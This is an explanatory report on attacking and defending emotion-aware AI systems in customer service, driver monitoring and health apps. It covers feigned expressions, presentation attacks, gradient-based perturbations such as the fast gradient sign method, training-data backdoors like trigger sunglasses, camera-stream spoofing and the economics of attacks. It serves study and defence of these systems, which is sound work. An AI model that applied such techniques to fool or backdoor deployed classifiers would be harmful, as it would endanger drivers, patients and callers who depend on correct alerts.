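# Adversarial robustness of emotion-aware systems in customer service, driving and health

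## Emotion-aware systems and how they can be attacked

An emotion-aware system is software that infers a person's emotion, or a related mental state such as attention or drowsiness, and uses the result in a decision. It may infer this from the voice, the face, written words or signals from the body (heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity). The research field behind these systems is affective computing, a term Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology coined in a 1995 technical report, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*. Call centres use such software to sort calls, carmakers to warn drivers, and health services to flag patients who may need help.

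Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps giving correct results while somebody tries to make it give wrong ones. It differs from ordinary accuracy, which is measured on data from people who had no interest in the outcome. A model can score well on that data and still fail against one person who wants it to fail.

### From sensor to action

EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, a privacy group's submission to the Dutch data protection authority, describes emotion recognition as a series of steps. The system takes in a source signal and extracts features, which for a face include the position of the eyebrows, the width of the eyes and whether the mouth is open. It compares these with features that people have already labelled with an emotion, and produces an output. In current systems, a trained model makes the comparison, and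 the output is an emotion inference, a label or score such as "angry, 0.8". The operator sets a threshold, and a score beyond it triggers an action.

Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024) built a typical voice system for *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*. The system turns a recording into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers that gives the energy of the sound in each frequency band at each moment. A neural network then processes the grid. Its convolutional layers respond to local patterns, its LSTM layers carry information forward in time, and its last layer gives a score for each emotion.

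Suppose a customer rings a call centre about a disputed bill. The software computes a spectrogram of the call, and the model returns "angry, 0.8". Because the score is above the firm's threshold of 0.7, the call goes to a senior agent. Facchinetti and colleagues cite an early project by Petrushin that used callers' emotions to rank voice messages and choose agents. Anger was the easiest emotion to identify in that project.

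In cars, driver monitoring systems estimate a driver's attention, drowsiness or impairment, and some also estimate emotion. A camera near the steering wheel films the face, software measures how long the eyelids stay shut, a model turns the measurements into a drowsiness score, and a high score triggers a chime. A health app might ask its user to record a short spoken diary each evening, extract pitch, pace and pauses from the recording, compute a depression score, and alert a clinician when the score stays high for a week.

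In the call-centre example, an attacker who lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.69 changes what happens to the call because the score crosses the threshold. A larger drop, from 0.99 to 0.75, has no effect on the call because the score stays above it. An attack on an emotion-aware system is therefore worth measuring by the actions it changes, which a fall in the model's accuracy indicates only indirectly.

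### Emotion, attention, fatigue and impairment

Anger, attention, fatigue and impairment are easy to confuse because a system can use the same camera or microphone to detect all of them. Anger is an emotion, attention is where a person's eyes and mind are directed, fatigue is a physical state, and impairment is a loss of ability, for instance through alcohol, drugs or illness.

European law counts only some of these systems as emotion recognition systems. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left that definition unchanged. The EU AI Act's *Recital 18* gives eleven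 examples, including happiness, anger, shame and amusement. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and specifically excludes systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers. It also excludes detecting a frown, a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses the expression to infer an emotion.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give examples of what counts as emotion recognition. Concluding from a smile that a person is happy counts, but merely observing the smile does not. Inferring emotion from typing rhythm also counts, but inferring it from the typed text does not, because the content of a text is not biometric data.

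Attention is hard to classify under this scheme. The Commission says that software tracking students' gaze during an online exam does not infer emotions, but that software inferring their interest and attention falls under the ban on emotion recognition in education. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's list, *Prohibited practices*, also treats monitoring students' or teachers' attention as emotion recognition. By analogy, a car that detects only that the driver's eyes have left the road resembles the gaze-tracking software, but one that infers boredom does not. Recital 18 does not mention alcohol or drugs. Impairment probably counts as a physical state, by analogy with sickness, since the Commission treats identifying sickness as outside the definition. The definition also refers to "intentions", but *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a policy analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, finds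 no guidance in the Act on how to tell an intention from an emotion when one system can identify both.

The discussion of customer service covers what the Act requires and forbids. This report includes drowsiness, distraction and impairment, although they are not emotions in the legal sense, because most research and testing on drivers concerns them. Without them, there would be little to report about cars. Drowsiness and anger detectors also share the same chain of sensor, features, model, score and threshold, so an attacker can target both at the same points. Results for one do not automatically apply to the other, though, because the two differ in how one could establish the right answer.

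### The gap between expression and feeling

Emotion-aware systems infer emotions such as anger from sensor measurements of a voice or face. The reliability of that inference has been in dispute for years. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and several colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 papers on facial expressions and, as Scientific American reports, found little hard evidence that faces reliably show common emotions. A smile may cover pain or convey sympathy. Jonathan Gratch, who works on affective computing at the University of Southern California, describes expressions as tools that people use to influence one another. Recital 44 of the AI Act similarly notes that expression varies across cultures and situations and within a single person, and lists limited reliability among the technology's main shortcomings.

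The training data have the same problem. Anyone can check that a photograph shows an apple, but the label "happy" on a photograph of a person rests, at best, on several people agreeing that the person looks happy. Speech research usually uses acted recordings. The three collections that Facchinetti and colleagues used, in German, Italian and English, consist of actors speaking set sentences in prescribed emotions. Human listeners recognised the intended emotion in the Italian recordings about 80% of the time. A model trained on such recordings learns how actors portray anger when told to. A high score on them does not show whether it can also recognise angry customers, which has to be tested separately.

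An attack is therefore hard to tell from an ordinary error. In a laboratory, the experimenter can tell them apart because they have the original input, the altered input and the dataset's label, and they count the attack as successful when the output moves away from the label. An operator has only the score and the caller to go on. If the software labels a furious customer as calm, the customer may be hiding their anger, the line may be bad, the model may be weak on that accent, or someone may have tampered with the audio.

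Suppose a hypothetical service mislabels 200 of every 1,000 calls. If ten calm callers in a batch of 1,000 successfully fake anger to reach a person sooner, the errors rise to 210. Nobody would notice the increase, because chance alone would make the count vary by about 13 between batches. Even counting the errors would require knowing how each caller really felt. Evidence of an attack therefore has to come from traces in the signal, a recurring trigger or a person's later conduct. Drowsiness is somewhat easier to verify, because falling asleep confirms that a driver was drowsy.

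### Four routes of attack

The easiest attack is to feign an expression by deliberately changing one's voice, face or words. The attacker needs no technical tools, no knowledge of the model and no more access than any other user, although repeated tries with visible results would help. Acted training data may make feigning even easier, because if a model learned anger from performances, a caller who performs anger supplies the kind of input it learned to label.

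In a presentation attack, the attacker presents a physical object, image or recording to the sensor in place of the real person. For example, the attacker might hold a photograph of an alert face in front of a cabin camera or play a recording into a telephone. This requires access to the space in front of the sensor but no knowledge of the model. Most research on such attacks concerns identity checks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a review of attacks on systems that read body signals, describes one such attack, in which the attacker transforms his own heart trace to resemble the victim's and plays it to the device from an ordinary audio player. Against an emotion-aware system, the attacker tries to pass as a person in a different state rather than as a different person.

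An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong output. Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge, including the model's parameters, so in practice the attacker is an insider, someone with leaked details, or a designer testing the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, or works on a substitute model. The substitute works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another built for the same task. Wu and colleagues add a grey-box case, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as some of the training data. An attack is targeted if it must produce one chosen label, such as "calm", and non-targeted if any wrong label will do.

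Besides knowledge of the model, an attacker needs a way to get the perturbation into the signal. Wu and colleagues list four constraints that early attacks on brain-signal systems left unsolved. The attacker had to compute a new perturbation for each recording and for each sensor channel, needed the complete recording before starting, and had to know exactly when it began. Needing the complete recording is a severe constraint for live speech, because the attacker does not have the whole sentence until the caller finishes it. Later attacks on brain signals relaxed these constraints by preparing one perturbation in advance that works on many recordings.

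The remaining route is to tamper with the training data or the data link. To tamper with training data, an attacker needs access, before the developer finishes the model, to a public dataset, a labelling contractor, or recordings that the developer collects for retraining. The most troublesome result is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misjudge any input containing a chosen trigger. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues recount, attackers added images with an ordinary pair of sunglasses to a face model's training data, and the finished model then put anyone wearing the sunglasses into the class the attackers had chosen. Such a model can behave normally on every input without the trigger, so a standard accuracy test may miss the fault.

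An attacker who tampers with the data link changes the signal after the sensor has captured it. This requires access to a point between the sensor and the model, such as a wireless connection, a phone app or a server. Wu and colleagues cite research in which a Bluetooth interception tool captured, modified and forwarded the data from a consumer brain-signal headset. With this access, the attacker can insert a perturbation directly, so it does not have to survive passing through the air, a loudspeaker or a camera lens.

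The routes can overlap. Wu and colleagues also mention spectacles that fooled a face recognition system. The spectacles are a physical object in front of a camera, and their pattern is a computed perturbation.

### How a small change moves a score

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe for a perturbation, the fast gradient sign method:

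x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, a list of numbers such as the cells of a spectrogram, and x' is the attacked version. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is for the true label. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing each number would raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) is the size of the step. The attacker thus changes every number by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the model more wrong.

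A linear model shows why this works so well. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A total above zero means "angry". An angry caller scores +0.4. The attacker lowers each input with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each input with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Together, the 1,000 changes lower it by 0.5, from +0.4 to −0.1, and the label changes to "not angry".

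The attack changes no single input by more than 0.05. In general, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so for a fixed ε the shift grows with the number of inputs. The same attack would move the score by only 0.05 with 100 inputs, but by 5 with 10,000. Spectrograms and video frames have thousands of values, which makes systems that use them harder to defend.

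Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.05, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical net shift in this example is about 0.016. Good performance on noisy telephone lines is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attack.

For a linear model, the method finds the most damaging perturbation of its size. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The one-step attack also succeeded against deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make these networks behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train.

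A speech model's gradient is easiest to compute with respect to the spectrogram, but a caller transmits sound. An attacker who works from the recording must propagate the gradient back through the feature extraction. Facchinetti and colleagues note that this step and the LSTM layers are strongly non-linear, so methods that take many small steps tend to do better than those that take a single large one. A listener may also hear the change, because ε limits only its numerical size.

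### Adversarial training and adaptive attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats it as a min-max problem (a saddle-point problem, in the paper's terms):

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

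The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on input x with true label y, without changing any single input by more than ε. The outer minimum represents the developer, who chooses the model's parameters θ to minimize the average of this worst-case loss. In practice, the developer alternates between attacking the current model and adjusting its parameters on the attacked inputs.

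In the linear example, the inner problem has an exact answer. The attacker can always subtract 0.5, so a caller who scores +0.4 counts as a failure during training even though the label is right. Training then has to push scores for angry callers above 0.5 or shrink the weights, which reduces the amount the attacker can subtract. The inner problem has no exact answer for a deep network, so the 2017 paper approximates one with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small gradient steps and returns to the permitted range after each one. The theorem that would justify adjusting the parameters this way does not strictly apply to deep networks, but the worst-case loss still fell consistently in the paper's experiments.

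Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a network for handwritten digits on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Its error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%. When the network trained on attacked images was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so a stronger attack would have produced an error rate at least as high.

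Developers usually test a defence against known attacks, but a real opponent may study the defence first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it, within the agreed limits on what the attacker may do. For example, if a call-centre vendor adds a filter that removes faint high-frequency sound and the old perturbations stop working, an adaptive attacker would compute new ones at the frequencies the filter lets through. If the vendor then changes the filter, the test has to start again.

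The same paper recommends running many attacks on each input and counting the one that does the most damage. Measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, is an upper limit because a better attack could lower it.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for a specific defence. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated and must be tailored to each defence. Trying only stock attacks on a defence for an emotion-aware system is therefore a rather weak test.

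Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. However, according to the survey of defences in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to large models, it reduces accuracy on clean inputs, and its protection does not transfer across threat models (assumptions about what the attacker can do). Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, usually cover only changes smaller than those a person would already fail to notice.

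The failure to transfer is a serious problem for emotion-aware systems. Adversarial training based on the min-max problem protects against changes of up to ε in each input. A caller who puts on a calm voice changes pitch, pace and loudness all at once, by far more than ε, so the training offers no guarantee against it.

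## Threat analyses: what an attacker gains in each sector

If changing one's own voice can defeat a model that resists small perturbations, the likely attack depends at least as much on the attacker as on the model. Security engineers study this with a threat analysis, in which they list who might attack a system, what each attacker would gain, what access each has and how much harm would follow. They can do this without carrying out any attack.

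### Who wants the inference to be wrong

In customer service, the inferred emotion can decide how soon a caller reaches a person, who answers and whether the firm offers a credit. A caller who wants any of these can benefit from seeming angrier than they are. The sums are probably small. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a complaint-handling benchmark developed in consultation with hospitality and service professionals, caps goodwill payments at 200 US dollars per case to approximate what frontline staff may give away. Staff can also benefit from errors if the firm scores them on how warm they sound or how contented their callers sound, and the system overestimates either. A fraudster impersonating a bank customer by phone benefits from sounding relaxed, at least if the bank sends stressed callers for extra identity checks.

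In a car, the system's estimate of the driver's state determines whether a warning sounds. A driver annoyed by the chime wants to appear alert. An outsider might want to trigger false alarms to distract the driver, or to suppress real ones.

In health, an emotion-aware system's output determines whether a clinician is alerted to a patient. Patients may hide distress to protect their jobs or exaggerate it to get an earlier appointment. A third party, such as a relative in a custody dispute, might alter the data to make a patient seem more or less distressed.

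The table sets out these motives. They are possibilities, and an entry does not mean that anyone has tried the attack.

| Sector | Decision that depends on the inference | Who wants it wrong | Direction of the error | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Place in the queue, senior agent, credit | Caller seeking priority or money | Calm to angry | Callers who wait longer; the firm |
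| Customer service | Staff rating, bonus or coaching | Agent protecting a score | Irritated to warm, or unhappy caller to happy caller | Colleagues ranked against the agent; customers with unheard complaints |
| Customer service | Extra identity checks | Fraudster | Stressed to calm | Account holder; the bank |
| Driving | Warning to the driver | Driver silencing warnings | Drowsy or distracted to alert | Driver, passengers, other road users |
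| Driving | Warning to the driver | Outsider causing false alarms | Alert to drowsy | Driver, through distraction and lost trust in warnings |
| Driving | Warning to the driver | Outsider suppressing true alarms | Drowsy to alert | Driver, passengers, other road users |
| Health | Alert to a clinician | Person hiding distress | Distressed to well | That person, who goes without help |
| Health | Treatment, leave or benefits | Person exaggerating distress | Well to distressed | Patients who wait longer; whoever pays |
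| Health | Alert, diagnosis or a record used in a dispute | Third party altering a patient's data | Either | The patient |

The direction of the error matters when an operator chooses a threshold. Suppose a health service raises its alert threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 because some patients exaggerate. Exaggerating enough to trigger an alert becomes harder, but a patient who scores 0.75 now triggers no alert, even without hiding anything. No threshold protects against both exaggeration and concealment, so the operator has to decide which error does more harm. In screening for suicide risk, missing a patient is surely worse.

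Where an operator can remove the reward, doing so works better than moving the threshold. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of customers who try to extract money from automated service agents, includes instructions for an online shop that forbid the agent to override policy or create discounts, and allow only public, documented programmes. In a shop that enforced these rules, an "angry" label might still move a caller up the queue, but it could not produce a credit.

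Research papers on attacks tend to describe the harm and leave out the attacker's motive. Facchinetti and colleagues, for example, open their paper on voice models with five scenarios. A customer-service system mistakes a customer's irritation for joy and responds badly. A diagnostic system classifies a depressed patient as healthy, and the patient gets too little treatment. A virtual assistant adopts a tone that bewilders its user. A police system for detecting lies labels a suspect's true statements as false, which could lead to a wrongful detention. A recruitment system mistakes a candidate's anxiety for hostility, and the employer rejects a competent person.

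All five scenarios describe plausible errors, but they are incomplete as attacks because none identifies the attacker. The irritated customer has no reason to want to register as joyful, nor does the nervous candidate want to register as hostile, so someone else would have to want those results and have access to the audio. The speaker has an obvious motive only in the depression scenario, and a patient who wants to seem well can talk more brightly instead of attacking the system.

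### A formal threat analysis of driver monitoring

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, includes a method for carmakers called threat analysis and risk assessment. In 2025, an international group of students, teachers and researchers published an assessment that applied this method to a driver monitoring system from the research literature. The system has an infrared camera above the dashboard, sensors in the seat and seat belt, a small computer that estimates head position, gaze and eye state, and a horn and a light for warnings.

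The analysts drew the system as a diagram of components and data flows, and used two software tools to generate threats from it. They sorted the threats into the six categories of STRIDE, which is named for their initials. Spoofing means impersonating a component, for example by sending the computer repeated images of a sleeping driver. Tampering means altering data or parts. Repudiation means acting without leaving evidence of who did it. Information disclosure covers leaks, such as stolen pictures of the driver. Denial of service means overloading a component until it slows down or crashes. Elevation of privilege means gaining rights the attacker should not have, such as the right to issue commands.

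Not every category applies to every component. The analysts applied all six to each process (a unit that receives data and issues results), three to each data flow and port, and two to each sensor and warning device, for a total of 115 threats. The four processes, three sensors and two warning devices account for 34. The remaining 81 match what 27 data flows and ports would produce at three each, so about 70% of the threats seem to come from the connections in the diagram. A more detailed diagram of the same car would have produced more threats, so the total reflects how finely the analysts drew the system and is a poor measure of how easy it is to attack.

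The risk ratings carry more information. For each threat, the analysts scored four kinds of impact on a scale that runs up to 10: safety, operation, money, and privacy together with legal compliance. A threat that could kill somebody scores 10 for safety, and one that partly degrades the system without endangering life scores 4. They combined the four scores into a severity, in which safety has five times the weight of operation, and money and privacy have less weight still. They then scored feasibility:

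- 10 for an attack over a network
- 7 for one that requires the attacker to be close by
- 4 for one that requires direct access to the system
- 1 for one that requires special tools and physical contact with the parts

Risk is feasibility multiplied by severity, so the same harm scores ten times as high when the attack comes over a network as when it requires physical access to the hardware.

On this scale, 95 threats came out as low risk, 16 as medium and 4 as high. The analysts attribute the many low ratings to the system's use of mostly local wiring for communication, which gives outsiders few ways in. They give elevation of privilege and denial of service as examples of high-risk threats and leave the full list to a supplementary spreadsheet. Elsewhere they say the central computer faces high initial risk from spoofing, tampering, denial of service and elevation of privilege. These are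 probably the four high-risk threats, since the number matches.

Most of this is expert judgement. The tools generated the list, but the participants chose the weights and assigned the scores over several rounds of review, using some historical data. They did the work at a two-week automotive security academy in Italy in 2024, with support from industry partners. Using a fixed formula makes such scores consistent with one another but does not make them accurate. The analysts also estimate, using the same kind of scoring, that standard controls such as encryption and message authentication would reduce most high risks to medium. They report no attack on a working system.

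Some of the judgements are open to dispute. The analysts rated the safety impact of most warning-device failures as negligible or moderate, reasoning that such failures do not directly compromise the vehicle. But if the horn fails to sound when a driver is falling asleep, that is about the worst failure the system can have.

The larger gap is that the analysts' scenarios don't include the driver as an attacker. In them, someone else tries to distract or confuse the driver, or to leave the driver without a warning. The feasibility scale gives physical contact a score of 1, which makes sense for a stranger who would have to break into the car and open the dashboard. But the driver sits in front of the camera on every journey and needs no special tools to put on dark glasses. The formula also has no term for motive, so an attack doesn't score higher if thousands of drivers would like to make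 it. The recommended controls are also aimed at attackers other than the driver. Message authentication can prove that an image came from the car's own camera, but not that the face in it belonged to an attentive driver.

### What an outsider needs

Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, built a tool that falsifies the video from a camera on an experimental car. The camera faced the road, so the work bears on driver monitoring only by analogy, but it shows what access the attack requires. They assumed a thief who wants the car to stop safely so that he can steal it or its cargo. The thief has already exploited a flaw in a control unit that shares an Ethernet network with the camera. The camera's video protocol splits each frame into about 265 packets. The tool sends forged packets with the right frame number just before the genuine ones arrive, replacing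 part of the picture with a stop sign.

The forged sign was an ordinary picture of a stop sign. Peri and Wool controlled the pixels, so they could have inserted a computed perturbation, but they didn't need one.

The same method could work on a cabin camera that sends unprotected video over a similar network. The thief's motive is less clear, because a false drowsiness score usually sounds a chime, whereas a false stop sign stops the car. The motive would be stronger if the car pulled over by itself when its software classified the driver as unresponsive, because attacking the cabin camera would then stop the car too.

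### Is acting cheaper than computing?

In six of the table's nine rows, the attacker is the person whose face or voice the system measures. This suggests, more generally, that people who control their own face or voice have little need for a computed perturbation.

The main argument for threat analysis comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Most research on defences assumes that the attacker receives an input at random and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face that restriction. Spammers write their messages from scratch. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. An attacker could make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by computing a subtle pattern of stickers, but knocking the sign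 over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original.

A caller is in the spammer's position, because the caller also chooses the whole input.

The economics can be put in numbers, all of them invented for illustration. Suppose that acting angry wins a credit of 20 with probability 0.6 and costs nothing. A computed perturbation wins the same credit with probability 0.9, but takes 2,000 to set up, for equipment, test calls and somebody's time. Acting earns 0.6 × 20 = 12 per call on average, and the perturbation earns 0.9 × 20 = 18. The perturbation gains 6 per call over acting, so it recovers its cost after 2,000 / 6 ≈ 333 calls and moves ahead on the 334th. In general, it overtakes acting once the number of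 calls N satisfies

N > C / (V × (q − p))

where C is the set-up cost, V the value of a success, p the probability that acting works and q the probability that the perturbation works.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. If the credit were 200, the maximum in the complaint-handling benchmark, the gain per call would be 60 and the perturbation would overtake acting on the 34th call. If acting worked 80% of the time, the gain would shrink to 2 and the perturbation would need more than 1,000 calls to overtake it. The assumed 0.9 is also generous, since the perturbation has to survive a telephone line and fit words the caller has not yet spoken.

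The literature has few figures that could replace the invented 2,000. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and those counted expenses but not people's time. Researchers usually count queries to the model instead. Apruzzese and colleagues show that this can be misleading, using the example of a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 but submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing pages.

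The weakest assumption in the example is that a caller risks nothing by feigning anger. Glikson, Rees and colleagues, in *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, ran four studies of how service employees compensate customers who express mild or intense anger. The results depended on the employee's attitude to hierarchy. Employees who readily accept differences in power found intense anger inappropriate and offered less for it than for mild anger. Employees who do not accept them found intense anger threatening and offered more for it, but when the researchers reduced the sense of threat, this group also offered more for mild anger. A caller cannot know which kind of employee will answer. If the software has a high threshold, the caller also needs intense anger to trigger it, and the employee who then takes the call may offer less because of that anger.

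Automated negotiators show a similar trade-off. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), language models bargained with one another. Angry buyers drew larger concessions from sellers but rarely reached an agreement, while happy buyers made the most deals. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) examined disputes between buyers and sellers and found that when sellers responded angrily, both sides grew angrier and the dispute ended in an impasse. A call about a small credit is shorter and simpler than a negotiation, so these results do not show how much a caller would lose by acting angry, but they make it unlikely that the caller would lose nothing.

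If the caller loses a credit of 20 on one angry call in ten, acting angry earns 10 per call on average instead of 12. The perturbation then earns more in total only after 250 calls. An ordinary customer will never make nearly that many, so acting is still the better choice for an individual with a grievance.

### Where the claim fails

It fails most clearly for attackers who make many calls. On the original numbers, an operation that places 10,000 calls would earn 120,000 by acting and 178,000 with the perturbation, after paying for set-up. The calls could also come from different attackers. If somebody built a perturbation that worked on any voice and sold it to 1,000 callers, each would need to pay only 2 to cover the set-up cost and would recover that on the first call.

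Two things reduce this advantage. An operation of that size would use synthetic voices, and a voice synthesiser can produce angry speech as cheaply as calm speech, so the attacker could feign anger at scale too. Making many calls also gives the defender training data. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any fixed procedure for making attacks produces its own distribution of inputs, which a defender can collect and train on. If the vendor retrained its model after every 300 of the attacker's calls, and each new model required a new perturbation, the attacker would never recover the 2,000. A firm that limits credits per account would also force the attacker to obtain hundreds of accounts.

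The claim does not cover attacks on another person, because an attacker's acting cannot change how someone else sounds. A call-centre agent cannot make the customer sound cheerful by acting cheerful, and the relative in the custody dispute cannot make the patient's diary sound despairing by acting despairing. In these cases, p in the formula falls to zero, and the perturbation only has to be better than the attacker's other options.

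Those options often work well, though. The agent can transfer difficult callers to a colleague before the software has processed much of their speech. The relative can provoke the patient before the evening recording. Someone with access to the server can change the stored score without altering the audio. A perturbation becomes attractive when the attacker can alter the recording but cannot replace it or change the score.

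One reason replacement may be impossible is that a person is listening. Even then, Gilmer and colleagues argue, an attacker doesn't necessarily need a subtle perturbation and may do better with an input that fools the person too. In their example, an impostor at a checkpoint with both a camera and a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both, to patterned glasses that fool only the software. Similarly, a caller who acts angry convinces both the agent and the model.

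A perturbation can make the person and the software detect different emotions in the same voice, which acting cannot do. The fraudster at the bank may be playing a frightened customer who has lost access to an account. The fear persuades the agent, but the software would flag it. A caller might likewise want an "angry" score to jump the queue, while sounding pleasant to the employee who decides on the credit.

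In the strongest case, both conditions hold. The relative can alter the patient's spoken diary before it leaves the phone, and a clinician sometimes listens to the entries. The clinician would notice a substituted recording, but a small computed change could shift the depression score while the clinician still heard the patient's own voice and words. The change does not have to be inaudible, because the clinician has no original for comparison and would probably attribute a faint hiss to a poor microphone.

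### Evidence from other fields

A threat analysis can show that an attack would benefit an attacker, but not how often such attacks happen. For emotion-aware systems, the nearest evidence on frequency comes from other uses of machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company on some 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found evasive techniques that had been familiar for decades.

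This is decent evidence that attackers prefer low-effort methods, and weaker evidence that they never use high-effort ones. The company's sample contained pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed a page with a perturbation good enough to make the detector confident and wrong. An incident database has the same limitation because it can include only what somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients and conclude, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

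Later work has not changed the picture much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, still cites the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that others had described as "real-world". In some of them, academics had attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. But an attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. A caller could attempt the same if something, such as a shorter wait, revealed how each attempt had scored.

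An analysis on paper also cannot show whether an attack would succeed against a real product, because a product contains more than a model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, which combines machine learning with other techniques in several layers. The outer layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, few events reach the deep-learning layer, and attackers don't see the result immediately, so they learn little from each attempt. A call centre may likewise check a caller's account history before granting a credit, and even a perfect attack on the emotion score would not bypass that check.

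## Laboratory experiments on voice emotion models

A call centre's account checks and credit limits matter only if an attacker can change the emotion score. Researchers have been testing whether this is possible with voice models since 2017. They had the recordings, the model and the correct labels on their own computers, so their results show how easily someone with access to a model's input can fool the model.

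### The first attacks

In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, Gong and Poellabauer (2018) attacked models that analyse how people speak instead of what they say. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. Most earlier attacks on speech software altered acoustic features, such as the 13 to 39 numbers that typically summarise each 20 to 40 milliseconds of sound, and the attacker then had to rebuild a recording from them. Because these features discard much of the signal, rebuilding could distort the sound more than the attack itself did. Gong and Poellabauer avoided this by altering the waveform directly.

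Gong and Poellabauer attacked WaveRNN, a network that cuts a recording into 40-millisecond frames and processes them in order with recurrent layers, which carry information from one frame to the next. To work out how an early sound affects the final label, an attacker has to trace the gradient back through every later frame, and each step tends to shrink it. If each step multiplied the gradient by 0.9, the gradient for a sound 100 frames (four seconds) before the end would be multiplied by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. In a trained WaveRNN, the gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples of a recording, so the fast gradient sign method could usefully alter only the end. Gong and Poellabauer therefore built WaveCNN, a substitute without recurrent layers, and computed their perturbations on that.

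Facchinetti and colleagues review this early work and report the results on IEMOCAP, a collection of two-person conversations performed by actors. With only two emotion classes, the attack raised WaveRNN's error rate from 16% to 48% and WaveCNN's from 15% to 42.5%. Perturbations computed on WaveCNN also worked on WaveRNN. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the attack removed nearly all the information in the predicted labels but did not reliably reverse them.

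Latif, Rana and Qadir (2018), in *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested a model that sorted speech into positive and negative emotions. Without using gradients, they added noise recorded in a café, a meeting and a station to each utterance, at up to twice the level of the background noise already present. Five listeners compared 200 of the altered recordings with the originals and could not tell the two versions apart for 96% of those from IEMOCAP and 91% of those from a second corpus, FAU-AIBO. At the highest noise level, the model's error rate rose from 43.59% to 66.87% on IEMOCAP and from 31.65% to 56.87% on FAU-AIBO.

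The IEMOCAP result is weak evidence because the model was already wrong 43.59% of the time before the attack, which is not much better than guessing. The 66.87% error under attack is also puzzling. Noise that merely hid the emotion would push the error towards 50% and no further, because Latif and colleagues averaged accuracy over the two classes. To exceed 50%, the noise would have to systematically turn correct labels into wrong ones, and the paper does not explain how unoptimised station noise could do so.

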